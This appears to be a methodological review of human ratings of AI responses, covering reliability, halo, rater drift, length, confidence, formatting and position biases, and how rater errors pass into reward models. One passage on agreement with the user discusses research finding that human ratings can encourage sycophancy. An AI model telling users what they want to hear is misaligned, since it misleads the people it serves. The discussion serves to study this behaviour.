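Highly reliable ratings can also contain errors that raters share, and averaging doesn't remove them. Suppose 10 of the 30 points of response variance come from shared errors and the other 20 from quality. The average of five raters' scores would still have a reliability of 0.77, but quality would explain only 51% of its variance. Adding raters could never raise that above 67%.

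Different dimensions can need very different numbers of raters. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers read 200 conversations about which film to watch and scored them on 18 five-point scales. The absolute reliability of one rater was 0.30 for accuracy and 0.12 for humanness. With about five raters per conversation, these rose to 0.69 and 0.41. To reach 0.8, a common target, a developer needs 4 × (1 − ρ)/ρ raters, where ρ is the reliability of one rater, or about 10 raters for accuracy and 30 for humanness.

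The conversations were between two people, so these figures may not hold for chatbots. A simpler model that did not include which rater gave each score estimated reliability at zero for 17 of the 18 dimensions. Müller and colleagues attribute this to differences in leniency, but the formula behind the 0.30 already counts leniency as error, so the two models should roughly agree. The zeros look more like a problem with fitting the simpler model. A separate measure of agreement gave 0.28 for accuracy and 0.14 for humanness, close to the main results.

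### Eight language models and three annotators

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) give the most detailed breakdown for AI outputs in *Two Emojis of Difference*, which reexamines their own benchmark. Eight language models summarized the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers scored every model's emojis for the same 290 Bangla sentences on a five-point scale. None of the 6,960 ratings were missing, so the researchers could separate effects that most data sets mix together.

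The first analysis produced a leaderboard, and 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models were significant in a conventional test. But the three annotators hardly agreed. Their average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and the correlations between their scores were 0.17 or 0.18. None of the 28 differences was significant in a test that treated the annotators as a sample from a larger population. Removing one annotator changed the winner in two cases out of three, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of annotators and last with another.

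Annotator identity accounted for 29.1% of the random variance, the combination of annotator and sentence for 22.9%, sentence difficulty for 7.3%, and residual noise for 32.6%. This breakdown excludes the choice of model, which the benchmark was supposed to measure. On a different scale, the total sum of squares, model choice accounted for 0.7% and annotator identity for 22.1%.

The annotators differed greatly in leniency, but this did not distort the leaderboard. Every annotator rated all eight models, so a generous annotator raised every model's score equally. The annotators' preferences for particular sentences also affected all the models in the same way. The annotators did distort the leaderboard by favoring different models. This effect made up only about 3% of the random variance, as calculated from the published analysis of variance, but the differences between the models were even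 smaller.

The reliability formula for comparing models shows why more sentences wouldn't have helped:

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_model×annotator/annotators + V_model×sentence/sentences + V_residual/(annotators × sentences))

The second term isn't divided by the number of sentences, so with three annotators it stays the same whether they rate 290 sentences or half a million. Sadab and Sakhawat put the reliability of their leaderboard at 0.34 and estimated that it would take 27 annotators to reach 0.8 and 70 to reach 0.9.

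Even 27 is probably too low. The published figures match a calculation that treats the observed variance of the eight models' average scores, about 0.012, as the true variance between models, although observed averages also contain error. If the models had been equally good, the annotators' differing preferences among them would alone have produced a variance of about 0.023. The standard correction for this error leaves an estimated true variance of zero, so the formula gives no answer. The study is good evidence that three annotators were too few, but it can't be used to estimate how many would have been enough.

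Its exact shares also shouldn't be applied to other tasks. Its estimate of how much annotators differ comes from only three people, and there may be no right way to express a sentence in emojis. Results can be very different on another task, as in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, where the nine raters agreed almost perfectly.

Researchers who ignore which rater gave each rating can also overstate how certain a comparison is. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used simulations to compare a model that matched human judgments with a copy that had 30% of its answers randomly altered. They drew the human judgments from real data sets, including DICES, the collection of chatbot safety ratings. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value (the chance of a difference this large if the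 models were equally good) was 0.019 when the simulation picked raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when the same raters judged all the conversations, as they had in reality.

The effect was larger for a set of social media comments that raters had labeled in batches of 20. After accounting for the batches, a significant difference in accuracy required 2,500 ratings instead of 500. A rater who misreads the guidelines makes the same mistake on many items, so 20 ratings from one person carry less information than 20 from different people. Pandita and colleagues recommend that developers seriously consider using more raters per item.

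### Halo

Psychologists have written since at least 1920 about halo, in which scores on different dimensions rise and fall together. This can happen for two reasons. In true halo, the qualities are related. For example, accurate answers may tend to be clearer, perhaps because the same model capability produces both accuracy and clarity, and a rater who reports this is right. In illusory halo, the rater's overall impression affects the separate scores, as when a rater enjoys an answer and gives it a higher accuracy score without checking its facts.

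Neither a high nor a moderate correlation between dimensions shows which kind of halo is present. Suppose the true correlation between accuracy and clarity is 0.5, and a rater's scores on each have a reliability of 0.6. Random error weakens correlations, so without illusory halo the two sets of scores should correlate at only about 0.3. If they correlate at 0.5 instead, illusory halo has probably raised the correlation by about as much as random error lowered it.

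Murphy and colleagues reviewed the research on halo and concluded that all the major elements of the traditional account were wrong or problematic. That account holds that halo error is common, inflates the correlations between dimensions, has bad consequences and should be removed. Their reasons were that researchers had not separated true halo from illusory halo and that the consequences of halo errors were often unclear. They proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

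Their objection applies to AI ratings as well. If a developer scores raters by how weakly their ratings correlate across dimensions, raters can most easily do well by adding random variation. Illusory halo may also do little harm if the developer only wants to know which response is better overall. It does more harm if the developer wants to know whether answers have become more accurate, because a friendlier tone could raise the accuracy score even when the facts are the same.

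Apparent halo is easy to find in ratings of conversations. Müller and colleagues found that satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase formed one tight cluster, while accuracy, usefulness, ease of use and transparency were among six dimensions in another. Humanness, rapport and novelty were more separate. Müller and colleagues call this pattern a strong halo effect and recommend using fewer scales.

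Using fewer scales may be sensible, but the correlations don't establish that the raters made an error. A conversation with accurate film recommendations is probably both more useful and more satisfying. The analysis also used each conversation's average across raters, which removes much of the effect of one person's overall impression. The remaining correlation is either true halo or an illusion that the raters share.

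*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between ratings from people and AI judges, with no clear distinction between categories such as coherence and consistency. The paper treats this as evidence that human evaluations are stable and AI judges reproduce them closely. But the same result could occur if people and AI judges both scored every category from one general impression.

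The Social Relations Model suggests a better test for halo in individual raters than correlating average scores. A developer can correlate the rater-by-response effects on different dimensions, where each effect is the part of a score that the rater's leniency and the group's opinion of the response don't predict. Suppose these effects are unusually high for rater 1's scores of response B on both clarity and accuracy. B's actual accuracy is the same for every rater, so it can't explain why this rater in particular scored both higher. If the pattern recurs across many responses, the most likely explanation is that the rater's overall impression affects both scores, although some raters may also have tastes that really do cover both dimensions.

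This test misses any halo that all raters share. To find that, a developer could change only one dimension of a response, for example by replacing a correct date with a wrong one, and have separate groups rate the two versions. If the wrong date lowers the score for tone, the raters' impression of the facts has affected their rating of a dimension that didn't change. Without tests like these, the high correlations in ratings of AI responses are a reason to suspect illusory halo but don't show how much there is.

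### The same rater on another day

The calculations so far treat each rater's habits as fixed, but raters also contradict themselves. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The researchers thought the slight preferences were too inconsistent to use, so they tested their reward model only on the strong ones. In a sample this small, however, the difference in consistency between slight and strong preferences could still be due to chance.

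Repeat ratings show how much of the disagreement between raters is stable taste. In the earlier example, 45% of the variance came from neither the response nor the rater's leniency. If repeats show that 20 of those points are stable taste and 25 are noise, asking one rater to score everything twice halves only the noise and raises reliability for ranking from 0.40 to 0.48. Asking a second rater instead halves both taste and noise, which raises reliability to 0.57 with the same number of ratings. Repeats are therefore better for diagnosing inconsistency than for producing the final scores.

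Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some raters contradict themselves because they had no opinion in the first place. They draw on research into political surveys, where people asked the same question months apart sometimes gave nearly random answers. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from datasets of feedback on AI outputs, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of raters would change some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain all of these changes. They accept that many judgments are probably stable, particularly when one response is clearly better.

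Consistency is a limited test of rater quality because raters can each give reliable verdicts while measuring different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. In the Social Relations Model, their disagreement would appear as stable rater-by-response effects, and the way to fix it would be to ask a clearer question.

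Raters may also change gradually over a project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labeled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The overall figure of 0.76, which counts as excellent by a common convention, does not show this decline.

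Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, yet speed had no clear relationship with agreement. Their average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers interpret as labeling on autopilot. But randomly ordering labels in the data set's overall proportions would produce runs averaging about 1.6, so a modest change in the mix of tweets could account for much of the increase.

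Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the longer gaps to exams and deadlines, which spread the work over more days. But timing alone doesn't explain near-perfect agreement on often ambiguous tweets. The students may have worked side by side and discussed them, although the procedure called for independent labels. Because the students labeled tweets rather than AI outputs, the study is useful to AI projects mainly as a reason to report agreement batch by batch.

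Mood and stress could cause a more serious problem if they affect many raters in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged strain changes which responses raters prefer, and that a reward model could learn these changed preferences. It sets out a hypothesis, five predictions and an audit plan, but does not show that the effect exists. The paper notes that most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who review harmful content rather than people who compare chatbot responses.

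The mathematical argument is sound whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose rested raters prefer a frank answer to a soothing one 70% of the time, and raters under strain do so 40% of the time. If a quarter of the ratings come from raters under strain, the frank answer wins 62.5% of comparisons overall. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions makes the estimate of that 62.5% more precise but doesn't move it toward 70%. If moods instead shift raters away from the rested preference independently, and equally often in each direction, the effects mostly average out.

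The measured repeat rates don't distinguish these cases. A rater who chose differently after three days may have been tired, careless or nearly indifferent, and ten people are too few to look for a pattern. Testing the hypothesis would require raters to repeat the same comparisons at different points in a shift, with a record of what each rater had worked on beforehand. If tired raters mostly changed their choices in the same direction, that would be evidence of a shared bias, whereas changes in both directions would look more like ordinary noise.

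## Sensitivity to features of the response

Response features are properties of an answer that a person or a computer can identify without judging whether the answer is good, such as its length, whether it has a bulleted list and how sure it sounds. A feature weight is how much a rater's score changes when one feature changes and the other measured features stay the same. Longer answers are sometimes better, and in those cases a rater who gives length a large weight is partly right.

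### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to describe how people judge what they can't observe directly, such as a stranger's friendliness, from what they can, such as a smile or tone of voice. A rater without medical training can't tell whether advice about a sprained ankle is correct, only that it is long, cites sources and sounds sure. In diagrams of the model, lines spread from the hidden quality to the visible features and then converge on the judgment, like light passing through a lens.

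A feature's validity is how closely it relates to the response's quality, and its use is how much weight the rater gives it. Bjornsdottir, Hehman and Human (2022) explain in *Consensus Enables Accurate Social Judgments* that people can judge others accurately if they use enough valid cues. A hurried rater may skip a valid feature, such as a correct dosage, or give weight to an invalid one, such as a confident opening sentence.

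A preference for length is an error only to the extent that use differs from validity. For a response that is x standard deviations longer than average,

average error linked to length = (use − validity) · x

If responses one standard deviation longer than average deserve 0.4 points more on a seven-point scale, a rater who gives them 0.5 points more overrates them by 0.1 points. A rater whose scores had no relation to length would make a larger error, underrating them by 0.4 points.

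The validity of length as a cue to quality depends on the prompts. Longer explanations of a tax rule may be more complete, but extra words add nothing to the answer to 7 × 8. The weight a rater should give length also depends on what else the rater knows. A rater who has checked every claim in two answers learns little more from their length, and should give it less weight than a rater who has only skimmed them.

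Bjornsdottir and colleagues point out that judges can agree on using a cue whether or not it is valid. But when they pooled 497,780 judgments of people from 45 data sets, accuracy was higher for attributes on which judges agreed more. The researchers had expected this because perception should usually pick up useful information. That reasoning may be weaker for AI responses, because developers train models to produce what raters like, and a feature raters agree on liking can spread to bad answers too.

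### The lens model equation

Ledyard Tucker gave the model its usual mathematical form in 1964:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

| Term | Meaning for AI ratings |
|---|---|
| r_a | Correlation between the rater's scores and the reference scores |
| R_e | How well the best weighted sum of the features predicts the reference scores |
| R_s | How well a weighted sum of the features predicts the rater's own scores |
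| G | Correlation between those two predictions, which shows how well the rater's weights match the right ones |
| C | Correlation between what the two predictions leave unexplained |

R_e limits the accuracy of a rater who relies only on a weighted sum of these features. R_s is lower for a rater who applies the weights inconsistently. C is above zero if the rater notices something relevant that the weighted sum misses, such as a contradiction between two sentences.

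Suppose the features are length and source credibility, which are uncorrelated in this set of responses. In standardized units, the right weights are 0.2 for length and 0.7 for sources, but the rater swaps them. R_e and R_s are then both 0.73, G is 0.53 and, if C is zero, the rater's scores correlate at 0.28 with the reference scores. If the rater became perfectly consistent but kept the wrong weights, the correlation would rise to 0.38. Correcting the weights without improving consistency would help more, raising the correlation to 0.53.

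A weighted sum is a crude but fairly good description of how someone reads. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research on human judgment, which found that linear models fit well and that more complicated combinations of cues usually explained little more. People differed substantially in their weights, even with considerable experience of the task, and became less consistent as the number of cues grew.

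### The truth and bias model

Tessa West and David Kenny's truth and bias model, published in 2011, treats a judgment as the result of two forces. The truth pulls the judgment toward the correct value, and a bias variable, such as length, pulls it elsewhere. The researcher chooses the bias variable and estimates the strength of both forces in one regression:

rating − average truth = b₀ + t · (truth − average truth) + b · (bias variable − its average) + remainder

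Here t is the truth force, b is the bias force, and b₀ is the directional bias, which is how far the ratings are above or below the truth on average. For AI ratings, the truth is the reference score. Suppose t is 0.5 and b is 0.3 points per standard deviation of length. The rater then tends to prefer a response that is one point worse than another if it is more than 1.67 standard deviations longer.

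The bias force differs from use in the lens model because it holds quality constant. If someone leaves the reference scores out of the regression and relates the ratings to length alone, the slope becomes

observed length weight = b + t · d

where d is the validity of length, in points of quality per standard deviation. With d at 0.4, the observed weight is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. These are the figures for the rater who overrated long responses by 0.1 points. The bias force is three times as large as that average error because this rater also responds only half as strongly as they should to real differences in quality, and the two faults partly cancel.

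Even a sensible rater can have a bias force above zero. If a rater can't see quality well enough to raise t above 0.5, a bias force of 0.2 makes the total use of length 0.4, equal to its validity. This rater is right about longer responses on average, but still prefers the longer of two equally good responses. The bias harms the ratings most in such pairs, as when a writer has padded one of the responses.

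Both models correspond to parts of Cronbach's scheme. Elevation error is the square of the directional bias. If the scores are overall scores for each response, r_a is the correlation r in the formula for differential elevation error, so the lens model explains why that correlation is high or low. It does not account for leniency or spread.

The way an error linked to a feature divides among the four components depends on which dimensions the feature affects and whether it varies between responses. If length raises the scores on every dimension equally, the error is all differential elevation error. If confident wording raises only the factual accuracy score on a form with two dimensions, half of the squared error is differential elevation error and half is differential accuracy error. If every response sounds equally confident, half is elevation error and half is stereotype error, and the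 error no longer affects how the responses rank.

### What 1,396 people rewarded

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed estimates of feature weights for AI responses. It analyzes PRISM, a public dataset of ratings collected in late 2023 from 1,396 people living in 35 countries. Participants typically held six conversations. At the start of each, up to four language models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses from 21 models.

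A computer measured 12 features of each response. Seven of these were text proxies, rough measures of qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, whose importance participants had rated in a survey. The other five, including length, had no counterpart in the survey. Chen and colleagues compared only responses to the same prompt, so a generous participant or an easy prompt could not create a difference between them. They also adjusted for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen.

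| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Coherence | 1.58 |
| Caution markers | 0.05 |

The length weight is modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest scores in a conversation. The model that wrote a response and the response's position together explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%. The remaining variation may reflect content the features don't capture, personal taste or noise.

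The weights also changed with the request. The length weight was 1.38 points higher for each standard deviation of prompt length, and 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, where people may have wanted more explanation. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the length weight was smaller, at 1.84 points, but still positive.

Participants also rated their favorite response in each conversation on seven qualities. They rated longer responses as more factual and informative, with a standardized association of 0.09. The text proxy for factuality, which counts numbers and capitalized words such as names, had an association of only 0.01. Participants may have inferred informativeness from length, which would fit the lens model, but longer responses may also have contained more information.

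PRISM has no independent quality scores, so the study can't show how much of the 5.56 points is error. The same observed weight could arise in three ways. If a standard deviation of length makes a response 5.56 points better and participants recognize quality perfectly, then b is zero, t is 1, and none of the weight is error. If length has nothing to do with quality, d is zero and the whole weight is bias. If a standard deviation of length makes a response 8 points better, participants don't reward length enough.

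Adjusting for the other features doesn't solve this problem. Most of the text proxies barely matched what participants perceived, so two responses with the same proxy values could still differ greatly in quality. Adjusting for the model accounts for differences in average quality between models, but not for differences between one model's good and bad answers. The median response was also only 57 words. Preferring a response longer than that is easier to defend than preferring one longer than 1,000 words, so the figure may not apply to today's longer responses.

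### What raters know about their own weights

Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7. Chen and colleagues tested whether participants who gave a quality higher priority also gave more weight to its text proxy. The average effect across the seven qualities was 0.09 rating points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so participants' stated priorities barely predicted the weights they gave the proxies.

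This could mean that people don't know what they reward, or that the proxies poorly measure what they care about. To find out, the researchers replaced each proxy with other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the response. A participant who prioritized creativity, for example, might favor models that other people found creative. In an analysis that included both kinds of measure, the average effect was 0.85 for these perceptions and 0.00 for the proxies. When the researchers matched each priority with perceptions of a different quality, the effect disappeared.

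The participants therefore seem to have had some insight into which perceived qualities they reward. The evidence isn't conclusive, since averages over many people are less noisy than the text proxies, and models that seemed good on one quality usually seemed good on the others. But the failure of the proxies alone is weak evidence that raters don't know which qualities they reward.

Participants also had some insight into their taste for length. Those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when counting only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the surveyed qualities did not detectably improve predictions of the weight they gave length.

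The reasons people give for a choice are less useful for finding feature weights. Participants' reasons had a standardized association of 0.55 with how they perceived the chosen response on the quality in question, but only 0.03 with how much longer it was than the others. A rater who says "I chose this because it was informative" may be describing their impression correctly without knowing that length helped create it, so developers have to measure length to find out whether it affects ratings.

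People differed in how much weight they gave to length. After each person's scores were put on a common scale, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people tend to give longer responses lower scores. An analysis with fewer assumptions could not rule out zero variation between people, so the estimated variation depends on the statistical model.

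Even if the differences are real, six conversations are far too few to measure one person's length weight. Chen and colleagues simulated people who differed as much as they had estimated real people do, then calculated each simulated person's length weight separately from each half of their history. The two estimates had a correlation of only 0.044. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 260 conversations per person. Adding any kind of personal information improved predictions of which response a participant would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people prefer in general improved them by 1.11. A developer who wants to correct for length will therefore learn more from pooled data than from profiling each rater after a few conversations.

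### Length

An experiment can get closer to the bias force by deliberately changing length. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practicing lawyers to compare AI-written legal work, such as clauses and case summaries. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions of each piece. The lawyers preferred the version with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. That version was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so lawyers who always chose the longer text would have picked it far more often.

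In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after the researchers replaced the weaker version with a longer one. For example, if the excellent version had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the replacement had about 1,300. The excellent version's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The researchers estimated the effect of length by assuming that being longer had helped the excellent version exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it:

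win rate before = 50% + other qualities + length

win rate after = 50% + other qualities − length

The length effect is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points. The other qualities account for 7.0 points, so about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. This estimate is very uncertain, and the share due to other qualities could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

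The drop of 26.7 points is large, but Yang and colleagues say the experiment can't separate length bias from real differences in quality. The replacement was a newly written text that may have contained more useful analysis, and nobody checked its quality independently. It's also unclear how much better the "excellent" versions were to begin with, because the label comes mainly from the instructions Claude received.

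In the first round, the lawyers preferred the intended better version 64.0% of the time when the two versions differed by 337 words or fewer, and 65.7% of the time when they differed by more than 960. A much larger difference in length hardly changed their choices. They may have treated being longer as a rough cue and paid little attention to how much longer a version was.

Questions with an answer key give better evidence that people can be wrong to reward length. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even though those answers were no more likely to be correct.

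Human raters don't always prefer longer responses. In the Chinese-language benchmark from Wen, Lou and colleagues' *CHEEMS* (2025), the responses people preferred were shorter on average than those they rejected, at 437.5 characters versus 454.0 for prompts from public data sets and 437.0 versus 446.4 for prompts written by users. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages, people preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, where they judged the longer one more relevant 85.6% of the time.

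The projects used different prompts and models, and neither comparison holds quality constant, so these figures don't show that Hindi speakers are more biased than Chinese speakers. If a weak model writes long, garbled answers, raters will choose shorter ones even if they would prefer the longer of two good answers. Still, the Chinese results are a reason not to apply the same length correction to every data set.

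### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and colleagues, 2024) found that people judge assertive AI responses to be more factual than they are. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of tone more directly. Each of 800 people read one AI-generated explanation of a moral verdict about a scene accompanied by an image. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a crucial step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The researchers varied only the tone, adding words such as "possibly" to some explanations and "definitely" or "without doubt" to others.

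Participants were less likely to report an error when the explanation sounded confident (estimated odds ratio about 0.61). If half the readers of a neutral explanation reported an error, about 38% of those reading a confident one would. Tone had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. A developer who asks raters only how much they trust a response could therefore miss that its wording has made them less critical.

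The researchers assigned the tone at random, so confidence had no relation to whether the explanation was sound, and any use of it was an error. But the estimate combines flawed and sound explanations. Readers reported errors in 15.5% of the sound ones, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. That would still be a bias toward accepting explanations, but not necessarily a loss of the ability to tell sound ones from flawed ones.

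The kind of error affected how often participants reported one more than the tone did. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. Confident wording is probably most harmful when a flaw is already hard to see, but this is an inference, since the estimated tone effect is an average over all explanations.

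More confidence doesn't always make a response more persuasive. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people how strongly they believed various claims before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in detail and confidence. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone moved beliefs the most. Highly confident ones also shifted how strongly people held their beliefs, but made fewer people switch sides. The study measured beliefs rather than quality ratings, so it doesn't establish that raters prefer a moderate tone. But it is a reason to test more than two levels of confidence, since comparing only low and high could miss a preference for the middle.

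Outside such experiments, hedging can be a valid cue to correctness. A response that says "I'm not sure" should get a lower score for correctness if the model is usually wrong when it says that. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged an AI model's messages in a puzzle task. They rated the messages' correctness at 67.3 out of 100 when the messages were descriptive and 56.1 when they were also hedged.

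The researchers placed these hedges on turns where the AI was wrong, which helped people tell right turns from wrong ones. In another version, the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went. These hedges appeared about as often but matched the AI's mistakes much less closely, and people didn't get a similar benefit. People still gave these messages a lower correctness rating (61.5) than the unhedged descriptions.

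Training raters to ignore hedging would be a mistake. Whether they should lower a score for it depends on whether the model tends to hedge where it is wrong, which a developer can check against an answer key. A rater who has already verified the answer doesn't need the hedge as evidence of correctness, but may still reasonably care whether the response accurately conveys the model's uncertainty.

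### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs. This suggests that human ratings could encourage sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. But agreement, like length, can be a valid sign of quality.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and a rater is independently right 80% of the time. The model is right 94% of the time when they agree and 50% of the time when they disagree, so the rater has good reason to prefer answers that agree with them. But suppose the question concerns a popular myth, and only 40% of raters get it right. Now the model is right 73% of the time when it agrees with the rater and 86% of the time when it disagrees. A rater who believes the myth doesn't know that agreement is now a reason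 to doubt the answer.

Raters may choose a response because it agrees with them, whether or not they are right. Without an answer key, preference data would look the same in both cases. Developers who want to measure the error should therefore look at questions that raters often get wrong.

In Park and colleagues' experiment, agreement with the AI's verdict had a correlation of 0.82 with trust in the system. People who agreed more were also less likely to report an error in the explanation (a correlation of −0.29). Readers who liked the conclusion may have checked the reasoning less carefully, or readers who found an error may then have agreed less with the verdict. The experiment didn't assign people to agree or disagree, so we can't tell these possibilities apart. Participants also answered the question about trust straight after the one about agreement, which may have made the answers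 more alike.

Wu and colleagues varied whether the AI supported or opposed a participant's opinion, and found that whether people thought it agreed with them affected how their beliefs changed. People sometimes misread which side the AI was on, so a rater may reward agreement that isn't there. But belief change is only indirect evidence of how people rate quality. To settle whether raters favor agreement, an experiment would need to give people with known beliefs two equally good responses that differ only in which side they take, and ask them to score both.

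Even that experiment would not fully separate error from taste on matters of opinion. If someone asks for help arguing for a longer school day, a response that argues for it does what they asked, so raters who prefer it are following the request, whatever they think of school hours. Paid raters may also be judging a response to someone else's prompt, in which case a study needs to measure agreement with the user separately from agreement with the rater.

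### Formatting and position

PRISM participants rated responses 1.93 points higher for each standard deviation increase in lists and headings, after adjustment for length and the other measured features. They also perceived these responses as more helpful and creative. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since numbered steps make instructions for replacing a tap washer easier to follow. But headings are out of place in a message of condolence, and a single average weight can't show whether raters reward this formatting where it helps.

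Formatting is easier to test than length because a researcher can remove the bullets and headings without changing the sentences. Raters who score the formatted version higher for clarity may be right, but scoring it higher for factual accuracy is an error, because both versions contain the same claims. The PRISM comparison doesn't hold the text fixed, so the 1.93 points may include differences in the responses' organization or content.

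Position, meaning whether a response appears first or second, is the simplest case. If the order is random, position has no validity, so any use of it is error. A developer can measure this error by showing some raters the pair in one order and others in the reverse order. In *PRIMEAPE*, AI judges of overall quality chose the first response in both orders 16.4% of the time and the second response in both orders 5.4% of the time. These figures can't be used as estimates for human raters, who may favor the first response less strongly or favor the second.

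Randomizing the order of responses makes a rater's position preference much less harmful. Suppose a rater's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but appearing first adds 0.5 points to a response's score. If a new model's responses always appear first, they will win 62% of comparisons against equally good responses from the old model, instead of the 50% they would win in random order. The preference still adds some noise when the order is random. A response that should win 73% of the time will win 72%, because the preference helps it in half the comparisons and hurts it in the other half.

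## Which rater errors a reward model inherits

If a rater is equally lenient toward two responses, the leniency cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other, so it doesn't reach the reward model. A rater's liking for flattery does reach it if only one of the responses is flattering. This result is derived from stated assumptions, not from observations of raters.

### What a comparison removes

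Suppose a rater's score for a response is a sum of six parts:

rating = leniency + prompt effect + quality + Σ (feature weight × feature) + idiosyncratic part + noise

The prompt effect raises or lowers a rater's scores for every response to one prompt, as when a rater enjoys cooking questions and scores all the answers generously. A feature weight here is the extra score most raters give the response with a certain feature when two responses are equally good, which is the bias force in the truth and bias model. The idiosyncratic part is the rater's own stable taste, and noise is the part of a score the rater wouldn't repeat on another day.

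If one rater judges responses A and B to the same prompt, subtraction gives

rating of A − rating of B = difference in quality + Σ (feature weight × difference in feature) + difference in idiosyncratic part + difference in noise

Suppose response A deserves a 5 and response B a 4. The rater adds 1 point to both out of leniency, takes 0.5 off both because they dislike the topic, and adds 0.6 to B because it compliments the user. The scores are 5.5 and 5.1, so the gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.4, entirely because of the compliment.

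The derivation assumes that the parts add together, that the rater picks whichever response would have received the higher rating, and that noise is unrelated to the features. It also assumes that the reward model has enough data and capacity to learn what the average rater would choose. Assuming constant leniency is safe when the rater sees both responses at once, but less safe when a developer builds pairs from scores given on different days. The effect of strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would remain in a side-by-side comparison, because it changes which response a rater prefers.

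In Cronbach's terms, elevation error cancels when a rater compares responses A and B. Stereotype error also cancels, because a rater who overestimates how accurate responses usually are adds the same amount to both. Differential elevation error remains, because it is error about which response is better overall.

Whether a reward model inherits differential accuracy error depends on how the rater combines the dimensions. For any one response, these errors sum to zero across dimensions, so they cancel in the total only if the dimensions are weighted equally. In the rice example, if factual accuracy counts three times as much as clarity, the errors lower the overall score of the accurate response A by 0.75 points and raise that of the well-written but mostly wrong response B by 0.5. The data don't show which weights a rater used. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026)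 points out that a comparison gives the reward model a single verdict with no breakdown by criterion.

### Scores and thumbs

When a reward model learns to predict scores, each rater's leniency affects its training data. Leniency that all raters share does no harm, since it raises every reward equally. Differences in leniency add noise if raters get responses at random, but they bias the model toward one kind of response if lenient raters grade more of it. Centrality shrinks the differences between scores, so the learned rewards are too close together.

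Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured how much such habits matter for 1,394 of the PRISM participants, who scored responses on a 100-point scale. A single rule for converting rewards into scores predicted new scores with a root-mean-square error of 25.5 points. Giving each participant a separate offset and slope, partly pulled toward the average, reduced the error to 23.3 points. Some of the improvement remained when the rewards contained no information about the responses, and Raj attributes the larger part of it to the offsets, which correspond to leniency. The share of pairs in the right order stayed at 68.3%.

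Raj also found that the Bradley–Terry loss on new comparisons fell by 5.7%, and attributed the drop to a minority of participants with unusual offsets. But an offset that applies to both responses in a pair cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If both responses got the same participant's conversion, the improvement must have come from the slopes.

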